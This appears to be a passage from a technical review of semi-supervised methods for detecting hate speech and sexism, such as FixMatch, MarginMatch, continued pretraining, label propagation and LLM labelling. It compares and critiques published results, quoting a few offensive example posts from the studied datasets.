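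Training on altered copies helps a lot with images. Sohn and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 250 labels. Plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 49.8 per cent. FixMatch, which chooses pseudo-labels using weakly altered copies and trains on strongly altered ones, had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. When they trained on weakly altered copies instead, accuracy peaked at 45 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent. When they used strongly altered copies to choose the pseudo-labels, training broke down early.

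Another test used only one labelled photograph per class. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 85 per cent, depending largely on which photographs were labelled. Labelling highly typical examples gave a median accuracy of 78 per cent, while labelling outliers gave 10 per cent, no better than guessing. With so few labels, a result from a single random draw is therefore weak evidence about a method.

### Using the model's past predictions and several heads

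*MarginMatch* (Sosea and Caragea, 2023) builds on FixMatch by selecting posts using a running average of their margins. A margin is a class's lead over the next-highest class in raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities.

Suppose the margins for "hateful" over five passes are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 for one post, and 2, 2.5, 3, 3 and 3 for another. With two classes, a margin of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.953, so both posts exceed a threshold of 0.95 on the fifth pass. Their average margins are 0.6 and 2.7, so MarginMatch would accept only the second post if the cut-off for the average were 1.

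Sosea and Caragea set that cut-off using labels they know are wrong. They assign 5 per cent of the examples in the pool to a class that doesn't exist and track the average margins for these labels during training. They set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of those margins, so only one in twenty of the known wrong labels would pass.

This should catch errors on posts where the model's predictions fluctuate. It probably won't catch a mistake the model makes every time, such as flagging every post that quotes an insult to condemn it, because the model's margin for the wrong label stays high.

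MarginMatch also uses a rule from an earlier method, FlexMatch, which lowers the confidence threshold for classes that have few accepted examples. The new threshold is the old one multiplied by the class's accepted count and divided by the largest class's count. This can make the threshold useless when hateful posts are rare. In the invented pool of 10,000 posts, the teacher accepted 245 posts as hateful and 6,050 as clean, so a threshold of 0.95 would fall to about 0.04 for "hateful". With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so every "hateful" prediction would pass and only the margin test could reject the wrong ones.

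On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, MarginMatch had an error rate of 37.0 per cent with four labels per class, compared with 48.2 for FixMatch and 40.0 for FlexMatch. Sosea and Caragea tested MarginMatch only on images.

MultiMatch brings voting into the same framework. It attaches three output layers, or heads, to one language model, and each head learns from pseudo-labels that the other two supply. In the version that Dinută and colleagues describe, at least one of those two must pass a confidence threshold that adapts during training. The weight of the post then depends on the margin test:

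| The other two heads | Weight of the post |
|---|---|
| Both pass the margin test and agree | 1 |
| Only one passes the margin test | A separate weight, set in advance |
| Both pass but disagree | 0 |
| Neither passes | 0 |

The rule in the second row keeps some harder posts that a strict vote would discard. But the heads share one underlying model, so they are far from independent. *MultiMatch* (Sirbu, 2025) reports the best result in 8 of 10 set-ups drawn from five text datasets, and a 3.26 per cent lead over the next-best method when the classes were highly imbalanced.

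### Small edits can change whether a post is offensive

All these methods copy the original's label onto the altered version, which is often unsafe for offensive language. *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks* (Leite, Scarton and Silva, 2023) gives examples from real tweets. Back-translation through German turned "Bitches and sports" into "Females and Sport". Synonym replacement turned "love you forever" into "fuck you forever". Swapping neighbouring words turned "Man that is terrible" into "That man is terrible", which changes a complaint about a situation into an attack on a person.

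Back-translation can also fail when the translation model wasn't trained on similar text. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) compared it with random word replacement and found that random replacement did as well or better on film, restaurant and product reviews. On scientific text, which was absent from the translation models' training data, UDA with back-translation scored 7.5 F1 points below the supervised-only baseline. Tweets full of slang and deliberate misspellings may cause similar trouble.

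Leite and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar finding. Synonym replacement and back-translation, used on labelled data alone, slightly improved some results on news and sentiment. On a hate speech dataset, synonym replacement lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and back-translation lowered it by 2.3.

One remedy is to leave important words unchanged. When classifying texts by topic, Xie and colleagues replaced only words that carry little information about the topic. Leite and colleagues suggest replacing an offensive keyword only with another offensive keyword. That would help with slurs, but a post like "the kitchen awaits you" has no offensive keyword to preserve.

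### Three kinds of alteration on tweets

Leite and colleagues then measured whether altered copies improve self-training. They used all the labels in two English datasets. OLID has 13,240 training tweets. ConvAbuse, a collection of conversations in which people sometimes abuse a chatbot, has 2,501 training examples, 338 of them abusive. For the unlabeled pool, they collected 365,456 tweets by searching for common words such as "in" and "is".

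A teacher model labelled the pool of unlabelled tweets. The researchers kept predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8, then discarded enough tweets from the larger class to balance the two. In the plain version, a student model trained on these tweets and the human-labelled ones. The "noisy" version added one altered copy of every accepted tweet, with the same pseudo-label. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds on five pretrained models. The table gives average macro-F1.

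| Dataset and model | Supervised-only | Plain self-training | With back-translation | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, DistilBERT | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| OLID, BERT-base | 77.2 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| OLID, BERT-large | 79.2 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| OLID, RoBERTa-base | 79.4 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| OLID, RoBERTa-large | 79.8 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| ConvAbuse, DistilBERT | 85.7 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
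| ConvAbuse, BERT-base | 86.8 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| ConvAbuse, BERT-large | 87.1 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| ConvAbuse, RoBERTa-base | 84.5 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| ConvAbuse, RoBERTa-large | 86.0 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.9 |

Plain self-training improved every model, by 0.6 to 1.5 points on OLID and 0.2 to 1.1 on ConvAbuse. (Leite and colleagues report 0.7 to 1.5 and 0.8 to 1.5, which match the table only if one takes the best variant for each model, with or without alterations.) The gains are small, since one point on OLID's 860 test tweets is roughly nine tweets, but they appeared in all ten comparisons, even though all the human labels were already in use.

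Training on altered copies mostly did not help. Compared with plain self-training, back-translation lowered the average score by about 0.3 points on OLID and 0.1 on ConvAbuse, and it was never the best option for any model. Using synonyms lowered the average by about 0.2 points on OLID and raised it by 0.1 on ConvAbuse, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better with synonyms on both datasets. Leite and colleagues conclude that augmentation decreases performance, but with only three seeds and standard deviations of up to 0.8, it seems safer to say that it makes little difference, at least on ConvAbuse.

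The results for word swapping match those for synonyms in nine of the ten rows, down to the standard deviation. That would be a strange coincidence for two such different edits. It may be a copying error, so the word-swapping results need some caution.

More varied wording didn't help either. Back-translation increased the pool's vocabulary by 39.5 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for synonyms and 4.7 per cent for word swapping, but did no better than the other methods. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Xie and colleagues' account, in which variety is the main advantage as long as the labels remain correct.

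#### Did the labels survive?

Leite and colleagues ran the first teacher model on the tweets before and after alteration. Its predicted label changed for 23.8 per cent of tweets altered by back-translation, 23.5 per cent of those altered with synonyms and 23.3 per cent of those altered by word swapping. Slightly more than half of the changes were from offensive to not offensive.

A model's prediction can change on an altered copy even when the meaning hasn't. When "I HATE ALL OF YOU" became "ALL I HATE OF YOU", the model stopped classing it as offensive, although the garbled version is just as hostile. Consistency training is meant to correct this kind of error by training the model on the copy with the original label. But "Bitches and sports" became "Females and Sport", which probably isn't offensive, so the original label teaches the model something false.

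Nobody knows how the 24 per cent divides between the two cases. Leite and colleagues knew of no dataset in which people had labelled posts both before and after alteration. Altered copies make up half of the machine-labelled training set, so if every changed prediction reflected a changed meaning, about 12 per cent of the set would be wrong for this reason alone. The largest drop in any row was only 0.7 points, so either many of the copied labels were right or wrong labels did little harm to the models.

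#### FixMatch on Romanian comments

Leite and colleagues' method is simpler than FixMatch because it fixes the pseudo-labels for a whole round. *Investigating the Impact of Semi-Supervised Methods with Data Augmentation on Offensive Language* (Nicola, Cercel and Pop, 2024) tested FixMatch itself on comments from a Romanian sports website. It used 9,945 labelled training comments in four classes (abuse, insult, profanity and other) and 65,000 unlabelled ones.

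In Nicola and colleagues' experiments, the supervised-only baseline had a macro-F1 of 80.2. FixMatch scored 78.9 with random noise as its only alteration. Adding random insertions, swaps and deletions of words lowered that to 77.9, and they point out that deleting a key offensive word may change the label. Back-translation through English and Italian gave 79.6, and paraphrases from a language model gave 80.4, about level with the baseline. They describe FixMatch as a large improvement, but in their results table all eight semi-supervised methods score below the baseline on macro-F1 when used without additional augmentation.

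One likely reason the effect is so much weaker than on photographs is that the image models were trained from scratch, so they had to learn from the altered copies that a shifted cat is still a cat. BERT and its relatives have already learned from pretraining that many differently worded sentences are similar. Both text experiments also used thousands of labels, which left less room for improvement.

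### Altering the sound instead of the words

A recording of a spoken post can be altered without changing what the speaker says. Adding background noise, for example, leaves a slur intact. In *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Multimodal Hate Speech Data Annotation and Detection* (2026), Rammohan, Ren and colleagues applied FixMatch and two related methods, FullMatch and AllMatch, to pretrained speech and text models. FullMatch comes from *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data* (2023) and also learns from examples that FixMatch would mask. On images with four labels per class, FullMatch beat FixMatch by more than a point on average. *End-to-end Acoustic-linguistic Emotion and Intent Recognition Enhanced by Semi-supervised Learning* (2025) had already used both methods on speech and transcripts to recognise a speaker's emotion and intent.

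Rammohan and colleagues found that the semi-supervised methods improved hate speech detection, with F1 scores reaching 0.851 on speech, 0.957 on text and 0.959 on the two combined. Adding speech to text raised the score by only 0.002. These are final scores rather than gains, so they don't measure how much the unlabelled data contributed. The team also examined the quality of the pseudo-labels, aiming to use them in annotation.

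### Paraphrases that keep the harmful part

A language model can rewrite a text under instructions to preserve whatever makes it harmful, instead of altering words blindly. Dinută and colleagues tested this in December 2025 on requests sent to chatbots and on the chatbots' replies. These are not social media posts, and a harmful request may be polite, but the labelling problem is similar because the harm can depend on one phrase.

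The researchers used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests and replies, most of them machine-written. They kept labels for 200 or 2,000 texts, half harmful and half harmless, and used the rest as unlabelled data. The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-base, a pretrained model with 180 million parameters.

To make the paraphrases, they instructed two small language models to find potentially harmful words, replace them with alternatives that kept the malicious intent, and lightly reword the rest. Both models were "uncensored", presumably because an ordinary chatbot would refuse many of the requests. For comparison, they back-translated each text through Russian, German, French and Romanian.

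The table gives F1 on the harmful class for requests, averaged over three random choices of labelled texts. The OAIMod dataset, from OpenAI's work on content moderation, and the Aegis 2.0 dataset of chatbot conversations were not used in training.

| Labels | Method | Alteration | WildGuard | OAIMod | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Supervised-only | None | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| 200 | FixMatch | Back-translation | 0.746 | 0.544 | 0.546 |
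| 200 | FixMatch | Paraphrase | 0.783 | 0.544 | 0.670 |
| 200 | MultiMatch | Back-translation | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.571 |
| 200 | MultiMatch | Paraphrase | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.672 |
| 2,000 | Supervised-only | None | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| 2,000 | FixMatch | Back-translation | 0.846 | 0.628 | 0.749 |
| 2,000 | FixMatch | Paraphrase | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.776 |
| 2,000 | MultiMatch | Back-translation | 0.840 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
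| 2,000 | MultiMatch | Paraphrase | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |
| 77,013 | Fully supervised | None | 0.870 | – | – |

On WildGuard's own test set, the best method raised F1 from 0.748 to 0.795 with 200 labels and from 0.828 to 0.856 with 2,000. The score of 0.856 is 0.014 below the fully supervised score.

The choice of alteration mattered most for FixMatch. With 200 labels, back-translation gave it no gain, while paraphrases added 0.035. MultiMatch gained 0.032 even with back-translation, perhaps because its stricter selection reduced the damage from bad copies. MarginMatch scored 0.767 with back-translation, between the other two, and matched FixMatch with paraphrases.

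Some of the gain may come from the altered copies rather than the unlabelled texts. The supervised-only baseline had no altered copies, and the 2020 comparison of word replacement and back-translation found that consistency training on the labelled data alone usually beats an ordinary baseline. In the worst case, that training gave a fifth of the improvement available from the whole pool. A baseline trained on paraphrases of the 200 labelled texts would separate the two effects.

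The results on other datasets are much less encouraging. With 200 labels, back-translation lowered F1 on Aegis 2.0 by 7 to 10 points, depending on the method. With 2,000 labels, every semi-supervised method did worse than the supervised-only baseline on OAIMod, and the paraphrases that had helped on WildGuard gave the worst results. MultiMatch with paraphrases scored 0.585 on OAIMod, about the same as with 200 labels, while the baseline rose from 0.531 to 0.659.

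Dinută and colleagues suggest that the model was too small to generalise well and that the pool lacked variety, since it came from the same dataset as the labels. Consistency training may have fitted the classifier more closely to WildGuard's style of request. The paraphrases could have added to this effect, because they too are machine-written.

With 200 labels, back-translation worked better than paraphrasing for classifying chatbots' replies. FixMatch with back-translation raised F1 from 0.586 to 0.610 on WildGuard, from 0.560 to 0.630 on XSTest (a set designed to catch excessive caution) and from 0.566 to 0.640 on Aegis 2.0. MarginMatch with paraphrases reached 0.469 on XSTest, 9 points below the baseline. Dinută and colleagues attribute this to the small language models, which sometimes paraphrased the texts poorly and produced noisy copies. With 2,000 labels, MultiMatch with paraphrases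 beat the baseline on all three test sets, by 1.5 to 5 points.

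## Can unlabelled posts improve the model without being given labels first?

Self-training and consistency training both rely on the classifier's own predictions for the unlabelled posts, so its mistakes can become training data. A team can avoid this by training the model on those posts before training the classifier. This improves the model's representations, which are the lists of numbers (vectors) it turns words and posts into. Only the human labels then teach it what counts as harmful.

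### Predicting hidden words

BERT's original pretraining hides some of the words in a text and trains the model to guess them from the rest. Continued pretraining repeats this exercise on posts from the pool:

1. Start with a pretrained model such as BERT, or RoBERTa, a close relative.
2. Hide some words in each post, for example "sandwich" in "make me a sandwich and stop talking".
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, using the hidden word as the label.
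4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and repeat over the whole pool.
5. Attach an output layer and fine-tune the model on the labelled posts as usual.

Step 3 needs no annotators or pseudo-labels because its training targets come from the posts themselves. The model learns the platform's slang and which words appear in similar posts, so a label on a post about kitchens may also change the score of one about sandwiches. But, like the original pretraining, this step doesn't teach the model how the platform distinguishes offensive posts from hateful ones.

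Most teams choose the hidden words at random, so they often hide words like "the". *Clever domain adaptation strategies for BERT in the task of hostile-language detection* proposes three ways to choose more useful ones.

Unlabelled posts can also shape the model's representations during fine-tuning. GAN-BERT, a method from 2020, adds a second network that turns random numbers into fake post vectors, and gives the classifier an extra class, "fake". The classifier learns the human labels of the labelled posts, but for unlabelled posts it learns only that they are real, which requires no label. The second network keeps improving its fakes, which pushes BERT to learn finer features of real posts. SemiMemes, which Pham and colleagues tested on MAMI, also learns representations from unlabelled memes.

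### Continued pretraining against self-training

In *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023) compared continued pretraining with five methods that learn from predictions on the unlabelled pool, including FixMatch and FlexMatch, all using RoBERTa-base. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over five random choices of labelled texts. The last column shows whichever of the five methods scored best on the test set, which slightly overstates their performance.

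| Dataset | Labels | Supervised-only | Continued pretraining | FixMatch | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 20 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| IMDB | 100 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 93.4 | 94.7 |
| SST-2 (short film comments) | 40 | 74.7 | 82.6 | 37.3 | 75.0 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 86.2 |
| AG News (topics) | 40 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 75.6 | 87.5 |
| AG News | 200 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
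| Amazon (product reviews) | 250 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| Amazon | 1,000 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 59.3 |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 500 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Yahoo | 2,000 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

Continued pretraining beat all five competing methods in five of the ten rows and lost to at least one of them in the other five. But a team has to pick a method in advance, and none of the competing methods did well in every row. FixMatch scored lower than continued pretraining in seven rows. With 40 labels on SST-2, it scored 37.3, close to the 33.3 that a classifier gets by giving every text the same label. Continued pretraining fell below the supervised-only baseline once, by 0.6 points.

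Self-training did best on IMDB's long reviews. SST-2's short texts are probably a better guide to tweets, and there it was much less stable.

Continued pretraining also needs less unlabelled text than self-training. With 500 labels on the Yahoo questions, it already helped with 1,000 unlabelled texts, while self-training needed about 20,000 just to match the baseline. Continued pretraining also worked better when Shi and colleagues drew the unlabelled texts from a different source. With 100 labels from SST-2 and a pool of IMDB reviews, it rose from 85.4 to 88.5, while FlexMatch dropped from 83.0 to 46.7. Continued pretraining only requires the model to predict words, so it can apparently learn from film reviews of any length, whereas self-training relies on the classifier's own labels, which are often wrong for unfamiliar texts.

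None of these datasets contains hate speech, and all of them are roughly balanced. A rare class might hurt either method.

*A Comparative Study of Pre-training and Self-training* (Wang, Lin and Lin, 2024) goes further and concludes that self-training adds nothing to a pretrained model. On IMDB, adding self-training to a pretrained and fine-tuned BERT lowered its accuracy from 88.8 to 85.5 per cent. But Wang, Lin and Lin retrained every student from scratch, which probably discarded the pretraining, since self-training without any pretraining scored almost the same (85.6). They also used thousands of labels and tested only ordinary pretraining, without further pretraining on the unlabelled pool. *Task-adaptive Pre-training and Self-training are Complementary for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion, and Shi and colleagues cite it as evidence that self-training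 can improve when it starts from a model with continued pretraining.

### A sexism competition with two million unlabelled posts

The competition EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism) allows a comparison on harmful content. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes its 20,000 labelled posts from Reddit and Gab, a social network with a largely far-right user base. The organisers also supplied two million unlabelled posts from the same sites. Task A was to decide whether a post is sexist, and it had 14,000 training posts, 24 per cent of them sexist. Task B sorted the sexist posts into four categories and Task C into eleven, and each task had 3,398 training posts. Labels were plentiful for Task A but scarce for parts of Task C, where the category "condescending explanations or unwelcome advice" had 47 examples.

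Several teams fine-tuned the same model with and without continued pretraining. The table shows macro-F1 on the test set, before and after.

| Model and source | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, Kirk and colleagues | 0.762 → 0.780 | 0.553 → 0.537 | 0.294 → 0.314 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, Kirk and colleagues | 0.824 → 0.824 | 0.479 → 0.593 | 0.152 → 0.317 |
| RoBERTa-large, Chernyshev and colleagues | 0.851 → 0.853 | 0.600 → 0.606 | 0.462 → 0.476 |
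| RoBERTa-base, Yu and colleagues | 0.821 → 0.829 | – | – |
| BERT-base, Mahmoudi | 0.759 → 0.832 | – | – |

Most of the gains on Task A are under two points. The exception is a 7.4-point gain reported in *IUST_NLP at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Mahmoudi, 2023). The same comparison gave a gain of only 3.3 points on the development set, 2,000 posts used to tune the models. The baseline seems to have done unusually badly on the test set, and giving the rarer class more weight in the loss was enough to raise the baseline's score to 0.783.

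DeBERTa's gains on Tasks B and C also seem to overstate the benefit of continued pretraining. Its baseline score of 0.152 on Task C is about half that of DistilBERT, a much smaller model, so the baseline was probably poorly trained. Mahmoudi fine-tuned a DeBERTa model without the unlabelled posts and scored 0.604 on Task B and 0.417 on Task C, both higher than the organisers' version with continued pretraining.

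Chernyshev, Garanina and colleagues (2023), in *LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, started from a stronger baseline and gained 0.2 to 1.4 points from the two million posts. Adding the text of other hate speech and sexism datasets to the pool raised the scores to 0.636 on Task B and 0.491 on Task C, about three points above the baselines, but lowered the Task A score to 0.848. Continuing pretraining on the competition's labelled texts alone gave 0.634 on Task B, so most of the Task B gain didn't need a large pool.

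#### Pseudo-labels on the same posts

Al-Azzawi, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *NLP-LTU at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, used the two million posts for pseudo-labelling instead. As the teacher, they fine-tuned BERTweet-large, a model pretrained on tweets, on the human labels. They kept only posts that it classed as sexist with a probability of at least 0.9. In the balanced version, they added 7,000 of these to the 3,398 sexist posts in the training set, which nearly matched the 10,602 non-sexist posts. They also tested a version labelled "double". The table gives macro-F1 on the development set for Task A.

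| Model | Human labels only | Pseudo-labels, "double" | Pseudo-labels, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.00 | 81.79 | 82.10 |
| RoBERTa | 83.00 | 83.72 | 82.45 |
| HateBERT | 83.58 | 84.25 | 83.93 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.00 | 85.19 | 85.87 |
| BERTweet-base | 84.00 | 84.73 | 85.68 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 86.04 | 86.39 | 85.47 |
| BERTweet-large (the teacher) | 86.55 | 86.07 | 86.12 |
| Majority vote of the three best | 86.85 | 86.19 | 86.01 |

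Al-Azzawi and colleagues suggest that the largest models gained little because they had already learned more in pretraining. But RoBERTa-large is also large, and it gained up to 1.9 points. The weaker models may have improved because they were learning from a stronger one. No student scored higher than the teacher's original 86.55, and the teacher got slightly worse when it trained on its own labels. The vote also got worse, so the team left pseudo-labels out of its final entry, which scored 0.861 on the test set and came tenth of 84.

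Real posts with pseudo-labels still worked better than altered copies for balancing the classes. When the team added back-translated sexist posts instead, every individual model scored 1.5 to 4.1 points lower than with the balanced pseudo-labels.

For Task B, the team couldn't train a teacher reliable enough to label the pool, but continued pretraining doesn't need one.

#### Which use of the pool worked better?

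*DUTIR at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest comparison within one team. It used 200,000 of the unlabelled posts for both continued pretraining and consistency training on Task A. Continued pretraining raised RoBERTa-base's test score from 0.821 to 0.829, and adding consistency training with UDA raised it to 0.835. Each score comes from a single random seed, so gains this small could be due to chance. UDA's confidence threshold of 0.45 filtered out no posts, because the more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5.

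Results from different teams don't settle the question either. On the development set, continued pretraining added 1.8 points to RoBERTa-base for Yu and colleagues, while pseudo-labels changed the score of Al-Azzawi's RoBERTa by between −0.6 and +0.7 points. For RoBERTa-large, by contrast, pseudo-labels added 1.2 to 1.9 points, while continued pretraining on the two million posts made no difference for Chernyshev and colleagues. The teams used different training settings, and Al-Azzawi's student models had the advantage of a stronger teacher model.

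The leaderboard results support continued pretraining, especially where labels were scarce. All top three teams on Task C used it, as did two of the top three on each of Tasks A and B. But the third-placed team on Task A scored 0.8740 with an ensemble trained only on the labelled posts, compared with 0.8746 for the winner. The Task B winner scored 0.733 using PaLM, Google's large language model, without continued pretraining.

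Teams that trained on predictions for the pool finished lower. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) used machine-assigned labels and came 49th on Task A. *Tsingriver at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Xu and Ding, 2023) used consistency training and came 57th with 0.818. *UL & UM6P at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Lamsiyah, El Mahdaouy and colleagues, 2023) combined continued pretraining with semi-supervised training on a small sample of the pool. These rankings are weak evidence because the top teams also used larger models and more of them. Kirk and colleagues found that the type of training separated the entries less than any other choice they compared.

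### Spreading labels through a graph

Label propagation depends even more directly on good representations. It does assign labels to the pool, but it takes them from neighbouring posts instead of from a classifier's predictions. The algorithm treats each post as a point in a graph and joins similar posts with edges. The weight of an edge is

w = exp(−d² / σ²)

where d is the distance between the two posts' vectors and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Each labelled post keeps its label, scored 1 for misogynous and 0 for harmless. Each unlabelled post repeatedly takes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

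new score of post i = Σ wᵢⱼ × (score of post j) / Σ wᵢⱼ

Here is an invented graph of five posts, two of them labelled:

- Post 1, "women belong in the kitchen", is labelled misogynous.
- Post 2 is "back to the kitchen and make me a sandwich".
- Post 3 is "make me a sandwich, woman".
- Post 4 is "I made a sandwich".
- Post 5, "I made soup for lunch", is labelled harmless.

The edges between posts 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5 have a weight of 0.8. The edge between posts 3 and 4 has a weight of 0.2, and there are no others. The unlabelled posts start at 0.5.

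| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After 1 round | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After 2 rounds | 1 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After 4 rounds | 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Final | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.5 labels posts 2 and 3 as misogynous and post 4 as harmless. Post 3 has no edge to a labelled post, so it gets its label through post 2.

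If the representation mostly records the topic, the two sandwich posts are as close as any others, and their edge also has a weight of 0.8. Post 3 then ends at exactly 0.5, so the algorithm can't classify it.

#### Why generic vectors failed on hate speech

D'Sa, Illina and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Label Propagation-Based Semi-Supervised Learning for Hate Speech Classification*, which used two collections of tweets, Founta (86,900 tweets) and Davidson (24,700). The tweets in both are labelled normal, abusive or hateful, and only 6 per cent of each collection is hateful.

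They first represented each tweet with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a pretrained model that turns a sentence into 512 numbers. They then propagated labels through the graph and trained a small neural network on the human and propagated labels together. The network did worse than when it was trained on the human labels alone.

The distances between tweets explain why. In Founta, two hateful tweets were on average 1.25 apart. Two normal tweets were on average 1.33 apart, the same as a hateful and a normal tweet, so normal tweets were on average no closer to each other than to hateful ones.

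To fix this, D'Sa and colleagues trained the small network on the labelled tweets, then used the output of one of its hidden layers as the new vector for every tweet. In the vectors from the first hidden layer, tweets of the same class were 0.81 to 0.89 apart, while tweets of different classes were 1.14 to 1.17 apart. Propagating labels using these vectors beat the baseline when few tweets were labelled.

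In the doctoral thesis *Expanding the training data for neural network based hate speech classification*, D'Sa (2022) reports macro-F1 scores for an extended version of the experiment. The scores are calculated over the three classes and averaged over five runs, using vectors from the second hidden layer.

| Dataset | Label count | Label ratio | Supervised-only | With propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
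| Davidson | 150 | 1 per cent | 33.0 | 48.3 |
| Davidson | 600 | 4 per cent | 42.4 | 56.2 |
| Founta | about 1,000 | 2 per cent | 58.6 | 62.2 |

(The thesis prints the last score as 68.2 but calls the gain 6.1 per cent, which fits 62.2.)

The 15-point gain on Davidson is the largest, but the baseline there was very weak. About 77 per cent of those tweets are abusive, so a classifier that labelled every tweet abusive would score 29. A random sample of 150 tweets would include only about eight hateful ones. With 3,000 labels, the baseline reached 66.4, well above anything propagation achieved with 150 or 600 labels.

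The gain also depended on how easy the task was. When D'Sa merged the abusive and hateful classes, propagation no longer helped on Founta at any label count, though with 150 labels it still raised the score on Davidson from 50.7 to 71.8.

The thesis also tests a pool of 2009 tweets from outside the datasets. On Founta, with 1,000 labels, this pool worked as well as the original one. On Davidson, with 600 labels, the score rose only from 42.4 to 48.7, less than half the earlier gain. D'Sa attributes the smaller gain to Davidson being built by keyword search, which makes ordinary tweets resemble it less than they resemble Founta, which is mostly a random sample.

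## What do large language models change?

With 100 labelled posts, the methods described so far have to learn what counts as misogyny from those 100 examples. A large language model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, has already picked up some idea of misogyny in pretraining and can apply a written definition without further training. Vision-language models can do the same with memes. Teams use these models in three main ways:

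- **Classifying:** the large model reads every new post and decides whether it is harmful.
- **Labelling:** the large model labels the pool once. A small classifier trains on those labels and then handles the new posts.
- **Checking:** a small classifier pseudo-labels the pool, and the large model reviews the pseudo-labels before they enter the training set.

Large models can also write paraphrases for consistency training, as in the experiments by Dinută and colleagues.

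### Classifying every post

Classification is "zero-shot" if the prompt contains no labelled examples and "few-shot" if it contains a handful. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that large commercial models agree closely with human moderators on explicit toxicity. The models are often more consistent than crowd workers, though not always more accurate.

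Performance is much worse on a random stream of tweets, where only 0.29 per cent are hateful. In the audit by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, achieved high recall only with very low precision. It gave only a yes or no for each tweet, so moderators can't use its answers to decide which flagged tweets to review first. The supervised models were no better at separating hateful tweets from the rest, but they gave each tweet a score, so moderators can start with the highest-scoring ones. The top-scoring 3.2 per cent of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones.

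Zero-shot classification of memes also falls short of fine-tuning. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Hateful Memes. The best zero-shot macro-F1 was 0.719, from GPT-4.1 prompted to reason before answering. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.80 after training on 8,500 labelled memes. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

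The other obstacle is cost. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 to have GPT-5.2 label 25,974 comments at late-2025 prices, or about 0.11 cents each. At that rate, classifying all 375 million tweets from the day of the audit would cost about $400,000. If a small classifier sent only the top-scoring 3.2 per cent to the large model, the cost would fall to about $13,000, but half of the hateful tweets would never reach the large model.

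#### Definitions that the models miss

The definition of harm built into a zero-shot model may also differ from the team's. Deligianni and colleagues tested this with about 520 Reddit posts, 43 per cent of them misogynistic. Their guidelines draw on psychological research and cover benevolent sexism ("Women need men to protect them") as well as open hostility. For comparison, they used a 2021 Reddit dataset whose guidelines focus on hostility. They gave three open models from 2024 either a summary of one set of guidelines or no guidelines. The table shows the F1 scores.

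| | Older dataset, no guidelines | Older dataset, its own guidelines | New posts, no guidelines | New posts, older guidelines | New posts, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Without guidelines, the models did no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.50 on the new posts. The new guidelines helped only a little, although human annotators applied them fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.68 compared with 0.48 for the older dataset. Deligianni and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a mainstream view of misogyny, which a definition in the prompt only partly corrects.

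The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators had a training meeting and the full guidelines, while the models had only a short machine-written summary. The new posts also come from forums such as r/MensRights and r/Feminism, which Deligianni and colleagues chose partly because their rhetoric is easy to confuse. The older dataset has been public since 2021, so it may have been in the models' pretraining data. Its scores also look too high to be macro averages, given how many harmless comments Llama wrongly flagged. Even with these caveats, a score of 0.60 is poor. A small classifier trained on a pool labelled by one of these models would learn the same narrow idea of misogyny.

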